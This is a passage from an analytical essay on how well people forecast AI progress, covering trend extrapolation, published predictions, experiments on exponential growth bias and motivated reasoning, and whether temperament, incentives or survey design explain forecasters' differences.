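Errors in forecasts of a score also grow over time, but more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend of 15 points a year for thirteen months. If it had risen by 20 points a year, a forecast of 15 points a year would have been about 5 points too low after one year and 50 after ten. When the rate changes, the error grows even faster. On METR's newer tasks, for example, the error of the line through GPT-2 and GPT-4 doubled in the six months after GPT-5's release.

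### New abilities named in advance

All the trend-based forecasts so far started from something people were already measuring. The clearest case of someone predicting a new way of using AI came from a different kind of reasoning. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI development. He described language models writing "notes to self", which resembles the step-by-step reasoning that became central to later models. He also described "bureaucracies" of several models that assign work to one another and check it, much like today's systems of AI agents.

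In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said he did this by thinking through what people could do with existing technology. He didn't remember whether anyone was working on such groups of models at the time. If someone was, his achievement was to see that the idea would matter, which he still couldn't have learned from a benchmark trend.

He was less accurate on dates and social effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not happen.

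*AI 2027* made similar predictions over a shorter period. It described AI assistants that could order food or edit a spreadsheet but would struggle to find many users, and more specialised agents that would begin to change programming. It also predicted that the best models would be good at hacking and could substantially help someone design a biological weapon. The AI Futures Project judges most of this correct, though it admits that parts of the scenario were already true in April 2025. The project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now puts the lead at two months at most.

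To make such forecasts easier to grade, Cotra listed ten tasks in January 2026 that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of the year, and the other five about 20%. She checked her forecasts that August in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Task she thought likely | By August | Task she thought unlikely | By August |
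|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Nearly done | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent long story game | Not done |
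| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could accept | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. With more than four months left, it had clearly reached two and probably a third. In mathematics, AI agents had found formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and some verdicts depend on her guess about what AI could do with better software around it.

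These forecasts came closer to describing what AI would be able to do than any index projection, and most are specific enough to be proved wrong. But they are fairly cautious extensions of abilities AI already had in January. For instance, it could already solve five of the six problems at the previous Olympiad and make shorter videos. Cotra notes that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, so the list probably makes progress look faster than it would on ordinary work.

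The commenter who questioned Cotra's 2020 date argues that forecasters should put more effort into this kind of work. In the commenter's view, people before the Industrial Revolution would have gained more from asking which industries would change first than from estimating when the revolution would come.

### Which forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's 2021 post is famous because much of it came true. Many other people have written predictions about AI, and few readers go back to the ones that failed. The post shows that someone can foresee such changes, but without a count of similar attempts, we can't tell how often people manage it. Alexander also had a reason to present Kokotajlo's record favourably, because his account of the post introduces *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote with Kokotajlo.

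A survey with registered answers avoids part of this problem because it keeps a record of everyone's mistakes, but some respondents can still do well by luck. If each of 421 respondents had a 1% chance of looking brilliant by luck, about four would, and those are the names people would repeat. Doing well over several years would be much better evidence of skill.

Forecasters can also misremember their own records. Cotra had the impression that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated AI's usefulness, but she couldn't check because she hadn't written down clear predictions. In the first year for which she reports registered predictions, she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated AI's usefulness.

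People who grade old forecasts also choose which claims to count. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* used trends in compute and algorithms to argue that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions, with three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. Someone who leaves out the four unsettled predictions could count three successes and one failure, while someone who includes them could say that most of the eight have yet to succeed. The scorecard at least states what evidence would change each verdict.

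## How people misjudge growth and resist unwelcome conclusions

Most of the forecasters in these records had past data and could calculate. The claim that people overlook AI's progress because of how they think concerns two more basic tendencies, misjudging exponential growth by intuition and resisting conclusions they dislike. Experiments strongly support the first, but they mainly asked about savings and epidemics. The evidence that dislike affects what people believe about AI is weaker.

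### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition. Research on it goes back to 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to forecast pollution. People underestimated the growth whether they saw the data in tables or graphs, according to *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 University of Utah dissertation. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more data points didn't improve their forecasts.

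Suppose a quantity starts at κ and grows by a fraction ρ each period. After t periods it is

κ × (1 + ρ)^t

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, give Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula for what people believe instead:

α × κ × (1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here α is at least 1 and β is between 0 and 1. Both equal 1 for someone who judges growth correctly. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a person asked about 30 days answers as if only 15 had passed.

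Schonger and Sele ran their own experiment in March 2020, first reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). They told students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, that 974 people had a disease and that cases were growing by 26% a day. The students estimated the number of cases after 30 days without a calculator. The right answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low. With α at 1, the median answer gives a β of about 0.39, as if the disease had spread for only 12 days.

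At 9% a day, the median answer was 5,000 and the right one about 13,000, which gives a β of about 0.63. People did worse when growth was faster. Both median answers were higher than the straight-line projection that some descriptions of the bias suggest people make. Adding the first day's new cases 30 times would have given about 8,600 cases at the higher rate and 3,600 at 9%.

People make similar errors with real data. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked American online workers how many COVID-19 cases the country had on each of five days in March 2020. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they were not simply assuming that the outbreak was small. But the question was about the past,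 so some of the error may have come from not following the news.

In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed online workers in 43 countries three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and asked them to forecast the next two. They paid a small bonus for accuracy. For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median forecast for the fifth week was 1,081 cases, while the actual average was 9,189. For a later phase, the median forecast was 18,000 and the actual average was 55,934.

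The data came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, which Banerjee and colleagues chose because the virus had hit them hard. Choosing countries this way makes underestimates more likely, just as Alexander's choice of solar forecasts did. Even a careful calculation from the first three weeks could be too low for an outbreak chosen because it had grown large.

### Ways of presenting growth

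Schonger and Sele described the same epidemic differently to four groups of students. Some students saw a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases.

| Growth given as | Question | Median answer | Right answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
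| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | about 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | about 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Doubling times probably help because people can count doublings, and ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. Asking for a time also makes errors look smaller, since a four-day error at this growth rate is equivalent to a 2.5-fold error in the number of cases. But that can't explain the whole improvement, because the share of students who underestimated growth also fell by about half or more.

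Forecasts based on METR's chart often already take the most helpful form, giving a doubling time and the date when AI will reach some task length. To convert growth rates into doubling times, Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works well for savings but fails at the pace of AI. A time horizon that grows eightfold a year doubles every four months, but the rule, applied to that 700% growth, gives a doubling time of five or six weeks.

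The students did even worse when they had to compare two growth rates. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid within 30 days if it cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The right answer is about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600, and 94% of students guessed too low. Many gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the two rates. People may similarly underestimate how much longer time horizons would become if they doubled every 89 days instead of every 131.

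Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the same weekly case counts either as numbers or as a graph. Those who saw the numbers underestimated growth less.

A logarithmic scale should help, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people can extend by eye. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, explained such scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% or 34% a day, the volunteers underestimated less with logarithmic charts than with ordinary ones. At 36% to 38%, logarithmic charts generally had an advantage only over ordinary charts whose axis extended far above the data.

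In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues found that whether an ordinary or a logarithmic chart works better depends on the task. They tested 95 students of foreign languages or computer science. When the students had to read a number of cases off a chart, 86% were right with the ordinary chart and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many who misread the logarithmic chart took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when it was about 300. But when the students had to predict which of two countries' paths a third would follow, 96% were right with the logarithmic chart and 60% with the ordinary one.

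When the students also had to forecast a number of cases, they guessed too low with the ordinary chart and too high with the logarithmic one. Someone who extends a logarithmic chart of AI progress by eye could therefore overestimate growth, especially if they misread the axis. The computer science students did no better than the language students at first, but they learned more from a short lesson on reading the charts.

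### Knowing about the bias

People can know about exponential growth bias and still show it. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of the students who saw growth rates thought most others had guessed too low, yet 90% guessed too low themselves. They may have thought they were exceptions, or they may have corrected too little for the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite research by Levy and Tasoff in which the people who relied most on linear thinking were especially confident in their wrong forecasts.

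A warning can still improve people's estimates. In a second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants gave steeper estimates than people who had received no warning, but they too underestimated the growth. Because the warning included the doubling time, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing about the bias.

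A third experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Guessing in steps raised the final estimates by 173%, presumably because each step required only one doubling. Both the warning and the steps also made people more supportive of social distancing.

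Earlier attempts to correct the bias often failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. If so, the same methods may work less well for AI, at least among people who don't expect it to affect them.

### What the public expects of AI

Meikle ran six studies to test whether people misjudge AI in the same way. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and they earned 10 to 30 cents each.

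In September 2017, he asked 213 of them when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done it. By his count, computers had already done four: matching images better than a person, identifying types of cancer, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors. The median answer was 2030 for cancer and 2020 for the other three. Depending on the task, 5% to 15% of participants said computers would never do it.

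These answers show that many people hadn't kept up with the news, but not that they misjudged exponential growth. Someone who hasn't heard of a poker program can get its date wrong even if they understand exponential growth well. Meikle also acknowledges that people might do better on tasks he didn't ask about.

His second study found the opposite of what he had predicted. He asked 388 people to estimate the years by which two milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and compared their answers with earlier surveys of AI experts. One milestone was AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The other was a program that can pass for human in an hour of typed conversation, a version of the Turing test.

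| Milestone | Chance | Public (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to do most jobs | 10% | 2021 | 2022 |
| | 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| | 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| One-hour Turing test | 10% | 2020 | 2020 or 2022 (Meikle gives both) |
| | 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| | 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

The public never gave a later date than the experts. If exponential growth bias had made people expect slow progress, it should have affected distant dates most, but for those dates the public's answers were 20 to 25 years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, only 21 of them had taken part in the Turing test survey, and Meikle lacked the data for a significance test. But it is the dissertation's most direct test of whether the public expects slower progress than experts do.

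Experts can also expect too much too soon. In a pilot study, 100 online workers gave a median date of 2055 for self-driving cars to cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Meikle that he was more pessimistic than most experts and that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. In 2025 people still did nearly all the driving, so the workers' later date may turn out to be closer.

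Meikle's third study tested growth bias without mentioning AI. He asked 455 people to imagine that a bank pays a fixed yearly return on $1, and to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating.

| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | 100% |
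| 100% | about $1 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | about $76 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | about $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

At 50% growth a year, the median error after 20 years was $3,285, which implies a typical guess of about $40. After 40 years, the correct balance was about $11 million, and the typical guess was about $135.

Few people forecast AI by compounding a single rate over 20 years, but AI measures can grow as much in far less time. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 3,325-fold in just under four years. Someone who judged that growth by intuition could be as far off as Meikle's participants were.

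### Accepting the growth rate but not the consequence

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. Meikle expected people to accept that AI is improving quickly but reject the unpleasant results. To test this, he asked 802 people how intelligent computers were compared with humans, and how much more intelligent computers became each year. He then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later. For example, someone who said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

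On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement with the result was 4.29 when computers surpassed humans and 4.54 when they surpassed chimpanzees. The difference was larger among the 318 people who had chosen one of the three highest growth rates, whose averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

The overall effect is small. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the chimpanzee group would agree more than a random person from the human group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both averages are slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards accepting even the unwelcome result.

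The difference may have explanations other than motivated reasoning. Surpassing a chimpanzee is easier than surpassing a human, so people who distrusted the calculation had a good reason to find the chimpanzee version more believable. Meikle also notes that participants may not have thought human and computer intelligence could be measured on one scale.

In his fifth study, he asked 639 people how much they agreed with four predictions, such as that computers and robots will be able to do most tasks that humans can do today by 2060. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 with good consequences and 3.66 with bad ones.

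This is better evidence that people resist bad news about AI, but a person can believe that computers will do most tasks and still doubt that mass unemployment will follow. Adding any consequence makes a statement harder to accept in full, and some of the bad consequences were less certain to follow than the good ones. If all cars drive themselves, for example, passengers can watch films, but it doesn't follow that the law will forbid people to drive. The good consequences didn't raise agreement, so the study found no sign that people believe a prediction more because they like it.

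In the last study, Meikle tested whether dislike and fast growth reinforce each other. He told 909 people that computers would either help with or replace a growing number of jobs, starting from 50,000 out of 125 million. Each year the number grew by 50,000 jobs, by 10% or by 50%. Participants then rated the claim that computers would reach essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate, bringing either prosperity or poverty.

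Agreement averaged 4.09 for prosperity and 3.48 for poverty. It was slightly higher with the slowest growth (3.99) than with the fastest (3.63). But fast growth did not make people significantly more resistant to the bad outcome. Meikle suggests that a larger sample might have shown such an effect, though this was already his largest study.

The difference between growth rates is also hard to interpret. Anyone unsure about the stated rate should find a claim about 4516 more likely than one about 2055, because it allows almost 2,500 more years for the growth. The date for the fastest rate also seems to be a mistake. At 50% a year, 50,000 jobs would grow to 125 million by about 2038, so participants rated a claim that was easier to meet than the growth rate implied.

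In 2024 Meikle and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah published *Unaware and Unaccepting*. A University of Kansas article, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. It reports that people underestimated AI's abilities and rejected the unpleasant consequences of fast progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. These conclusions match the dissertation's, but the positive results look stronger without the second study's failed prediction beside them.

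The university's article about underestimating exponential growth also shows how easily people get such numbers wrong. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The actual amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. It is unclear whether the error was Meikle's or was introduced in the article.

### With data, a log plot and a calculator

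Anyone with a calculator could have caught that mistake, and Meikle's participants could have used one to find the right bank balance in seconds. Meikle acknowledges that people judging AI can do the calculation too. The huge errors in the growth experiments are therefore weak evidence about a forecaster who fits a line to METR's data, but stronger evidence about the managers and officials who read the forecast and judge its consequences by intuition.

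The experimenters also gave people the growth rate and usually told them to assume it would continue. Choosing the rate and deciding how long it will last are the hard parts of forecasting AI. Cotra's 2020 model, for example, compounded growth correctly but used too low a rate of algorithmic progress. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on revenue. If people generally failed to grasp exponential growth, both forecasts should have been too low.

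The participants in Meikle's chimpanzee experiment were closer to a real forecaster's position, because he did the calculation for them and they only had to decide whether to believe it. Most of their hesitation can't have come from disliking the result, since they were barely more willing to accept the same result about chimpanzees. Their hesitation may have been reasonable, because fifty years of constant growth is a strong assumption and it isn't clear what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean. But a forecaster who rejects every calculated result that looks absurd will also reject the ones that turn out to be right.

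Motivated reasoning could affect a forecaster's choices even when the arithmetic is correct. Forecasts from METR's data depend heavily on the year the trend line starts, so someone who wants a particular answer can find a reason to pick the year that gives it. Motivated reasoning can also favour forecasts of fast progress. Meikle suggests that experts may be too optimistic about AI because many are working to build it, and people who sell AI or have publicly warned about it also have reasons to prefer early dates. His experiments can't show how strong any of these pressures are, because the participants were members of the public answering questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

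## Whether temperament and thinking style explain who foresees AI progress

Nearly everyone intuitively misjudges exponential growth, so this can't explain why two well-informed people expect different things from the same chart. Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation offers an explanation based on how people differ. Its title contrasts empiricists, who wait for proof, with extrapolators, who act on where a trend seems to be heading. If this difference is stable and important, a person's type should predict whether they turn out to be right about AI.

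### Waiting for proof

Hammond cites the S-curve from Ge and colleagues at Wharton as an example of what he calls "exponential blindness." He writes that new models released by OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the paper appeared effectively debunked it. The curve did fail quickly, but this is weak evidence about temperament, because Ge and colleagues didn't rule out continued exponential growth and people of any temperament can fit a curve badly.

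The essayist Freddie deBoer is much closer to Hammond's empiricist. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he tells others to "prove, don't predict", and promises to take extreme claims about AI seriously once someone can show him effects that are already happening.

Yet deBoer makes predictions too. He considers the usual forecasts about AI very unlikely to come true, and he offered to bet on its effects over the next three years. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he calls the expectation that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". That is also an extrapolation, and it doesn't specify whether the level of capability or its growth rate stays the same. If time horizons double every four months, those two assumptions lead to forecasts for next year that differ by a factor of eight.

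People who extrapolate trends can also claim to be the empiricists. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Everyone who invested has received 144% of their money back after two years, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson cites this as empirical evidence that the returns will continue and dismisses doubts about the owner's finances as elaborate theory, but an investor who asks what produces the returns avoids losing their money.

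Extrapolators also disagree among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolates from the long-run growth of the world economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes him as expecting AI to bring much faster growth, but over roughly a decade, which he thinks gives engineers plenty of time to notice dangerous faults. Someone who extrapolates from METR's time horizons may expect far less warning. Both extrapolate, so a tendency to extrapolate can't explain why they disagree.

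### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such disputes to philosophical assumptions about technological change. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, from sceptics, who doubt it will. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions from transformationalists, and strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

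Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- Over what length of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

To answer the third, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles each new advance must overcome. If innovations grow faster, progress accelerates. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress slows, and if both grow at the same rate, it stays roughly steady. As evidence of bottlenecks, they cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

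These philosophical questions matter most to forecasts about the whole course of history, so they explain more of the disagreement about 2060 than about next year. Someone who predicts METR's time horizons for the next year doesn't need to decide whether a machine that fixes software is truly intelligent. Fisher and Severini say that science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions, but researchers can measure whether AI progress is speeding up over a few years, as Epoch AI did.

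Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis show that the same habit of mind can lead to opposite conclusions. Both extend curves over very long periods, but they disagree about which curve to use. Kurzweil, an inventor, argues that each technology follows an S-curve but that successive S-curves add up to lasting exponential growth. Much of his data came from Modis, who has fitted S-curves to a great many trends and thinks the overall growth will level off too.

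Fisher and Severini also report a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that supporters of the temperament theory might cite. Hinton says disposition explains why some people expect a technological utopia and others fear disaster, and he attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". But he was talking about whether advanced AI will turn out well, which two people can disagree about even if they both expect it to arrive in 2030.

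### What good forecasters have in common

Research on forecasting tests more directly whether traits matter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts made predictions too vague to grade. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait for it to pass.

In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had thousands of volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. In 2015 they and their colleagues published an analysis of 743 of these forecasters, using a questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Its correlation with accuracy was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for a test of abstract reasoning and about 0.5 for how often people updated their forecasts. Squaring a correlation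 gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so taken separately, these measures account for about 1%, 4% and 25% of the variation in accuracy.

The best predictor, frequent updating, was thus something people did while forecasting. Part of its effect was mechanical, because the project scored forecasts for each day a question was open, and people who updated often had forecasts based on newer information. Frequent updating may reflect interest and free time as much as temperament.

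People can learn some of these habits, which suggests that a forecaster's style is at least partly a skill. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability, including how to use base rates (how often similar things have happened before). They scored roughly 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers.

The volunteers' questions were mostly about politics and economics. No published study appears to have measured people's traits and then scored their forecasts of AI progress. The closest evidence is AI Digest's survey for 2025, in which people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. But that expectation is a belief people can hold for many reasons, not a temperament or thinking style, and the survey covered only one year.

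### Whether base rates mislead forecasters about AI

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did, but their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon removal were closer to the actual figures than the experts' were. Relying on base rates in an unusually fast-changing field might explain the AI result, but a general tendency to expect less change than experts do would explain both. That tendency would make forecasts worse for fast-moving technologies and better for slow ones, so a forecaster can't judge it from AI forecasts alone.

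A base rate also depends on what one compares. In 2022, someone forecasting whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad could have started from how often an AI system had done so, which was never. They could also have started from how much AI scores on mathematics tests usually rise in three years, which leads to something like a trend line. Only the first base rate suggests that AI wouldn't win gold. The tournament scores don't show which kind superforecasters used, or whether base rates caused their errors.

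The tournament also kept participants from updating their forecasts after it ended, and updating is the habit most strongly linked to accuracy. They finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the last of the AI results arrived in July 2025. In the Good Judgment Project, they could have revised their forecasts many times in between.

Mounk, in *Here's Why Experts Keep Being Wrong About the Future*, describes a similar failure among political scientists. Scholars dismissed Donald Trump's chances in 2016 because a leading theory held that party elites effectively choose America's presidential candidates. Mounk thinks social scientists are now making the same mistake about AI by relying uncritically on recent data. But his advice to distrust recent data would also count against people who extrapolate AI trends, who might rely on the growth of time horizons much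 as the political scientists relied on past elections.

### Overconfidence and the effect of wording

People who expect rapid change have a long record of overconfidence. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to all technology and then to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

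People who expect growth to level off can make the opposite mistake. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%, though he warned that this figure was only notional. In the United States, internet use has since reached about 92%, and Fisher and Severini note that it is still rising. An S-curve was a sensible choice for a percentage, but Modis couldn't determine the ceiling from it.

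Optimists about AI have been wrong before, and it is hard to know in hindsight who would have recognized the mistake at the time. Open Philanthropy (2016) looked back at the optimism of early AI researchers and at critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The author guessed that Dreyfus would have persuaded him then, but wasn't confident. People who now feel sure they have the right temperament for forecasting face the same difficulty, because they already know which predictions came true.

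Some apparent differences in outlook come from the wording of survey questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first.

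Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to a question about tasks or one about occupations, so temperament can't explain the 69-year gap between the answers. Someone comparing a researcher from each group could easily mistake the one asked about tasks for an extrapolator and the one asked about occupations for a sceptic. The size of the gap also suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind, so it is risky to infer a lasting disposition from a single answer.

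### Knowledge, experience and community

Knowledge of the field is the most obvious rival explanation, and it may be why domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI in 2022. But people who know the evidence well still disagree. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers from the same team discuss why their expected dates for major milestones, such as sustained economic growth above 5% a year, differ by factors of two or three. They trace the difference partly to intuitions and assumptions, so temperament may still play some part.

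Clark's account of changing his mind is some evidence that temperament isn't decisive. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) describes himself as "wired for skepticism" by personality and by his background as a journalist, but says a decade of seeing new abilities emerge convinced him that AI will go further than almost anyone expects. However, he co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and people aren't always good judges of their own personalities.

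Dylan Matthews has no such stake in an AI company. In a 2015 Vox article, he warned charitable donors against being distracted by speculative risks from AI. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes a change in the opposite direction. Its writer considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, then gave up this view after reading the physicist David Deutsch on knowledge and creativity. A stable trait might affect how quickly people change their minds, but it can't by itself explain why they do.

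That writer had adopted the earlier view "almost by default" from the surrounding communities, which suggests another explanation. Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* describes a genre of forum posts, articles and scenarios in which writers interpret the present in terms of a coming transformation. People who read mainly this literature may come to expect that transformation regardless of their temperament.

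Communities can encourage doubt in the same way. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the American left believes language models merely predict the next word, and that it takes this to settle what AI will ever be able to do. deBoer, himself on the left, counters that sceptics are rare in the media and that most commentators accept extreme predictions. Neither offers a count, so it is unclear which view social pressure favours overall, and the answer may well differ between groups.

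Doubting AI progress for many years doesn't necessarily reflect a general tendency to doubt new technology, because a person may be applying the same theory each time. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at each new version of GPT since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent. This is an opponent's summary of Pinker's views, but the same position would follow from Pinker's argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and poor at others.

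### Incentives and who gets counted

Incentives can distort a forecast, but forecasters may have formed their beliefs before they had the incentive. Slow Boring's *It's not “bad marketing” from A.I. companies* argues that OpenAI's founders sincerely expected AI to transform the world long before they released GPT-2. On that account, people join AI companies because they already expect rapid progress. A survey of staff would then find unusually many people who expect it, even if the companies had not influenced their views.

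The same thing happens when people choose whether to answer a survey. Fisher and Severini point out that one of the surveys behind Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* had a response rate of 31%. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think human-level AI is near. If 50% of that half reply but only 12% of the others do, the response rate is 31%, and about 81% of the replies come from people who think it is near, even though the true share is 50%.

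In an informal survey of 125 readers of one blog, summarised by Putera, respondents in different occupations gave similar median dates for AI that can do 90% of today's knowledge work. The earliest, 2028, came from people who work on forecasting, policy and safety. The groups differed more on how long it would then take for such AI to actually do at least half of knowledge work. People who build AI systems expected eight years, while others working in AI expected four. Experience of putting AI to use might explain the difference, but the groups were small, and only three respondents were technical safety researchers.

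Public statements are also an imperfect record of who saw something coming. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson saw early in 2020 that COVID-19 was growing exponentially, but he did too little to warn a friend, whose parents later caught the disease. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, Aaronson (2020) apologises to her and says he had been afraid of ridicule. Anyone judging him by his warnings would have thought he missed the trend. Other people speak up for attention. Harford recalls that Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that had come true, even though his methods worked poorly.

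Matthews makes the best case that a trait explains who foresees AI progress. He says that people who took AI seriously a decade ago didn't share a forecast, but were all open to the possibility that it would matter enormously. That openness led some of them to choose careers that later proved important. But openness helps with forecasting only if people are more open to ideas that turn out to be right than to ideas that turn out to be wrong. To judge that, we would need to know which other unlikely ideas the same people took seriously, and how many of those turned out to be right.

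A good test would measure people's traits in advance, give everyone the same data, and score their forecasts on both fast-moving technologies, such as AI, and slow-moving ones, such as hydrogen. Scoring both would separate skilled forecasters from people who simply expect growth, who would do well on AI but badly on hydrogen. Researchers could also randomly give some participants training or extra information about AI to see whether this matters more than the traits.

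### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true

People on different sides of the AI debate offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. Hammond attributes doubt to exponential blindness, while deBoer attributes belief in AI to a hunger for deliverance that is "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses people worried about AI as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. All of these explanations could be accurate about some people without affecting how fast AI progresses.

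Someone's belief is evidence only if they would have been less likely to hold it had it been false. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change our minds:

odds after hearing the belief = odds before × P(belief if true) / P(belief if false)

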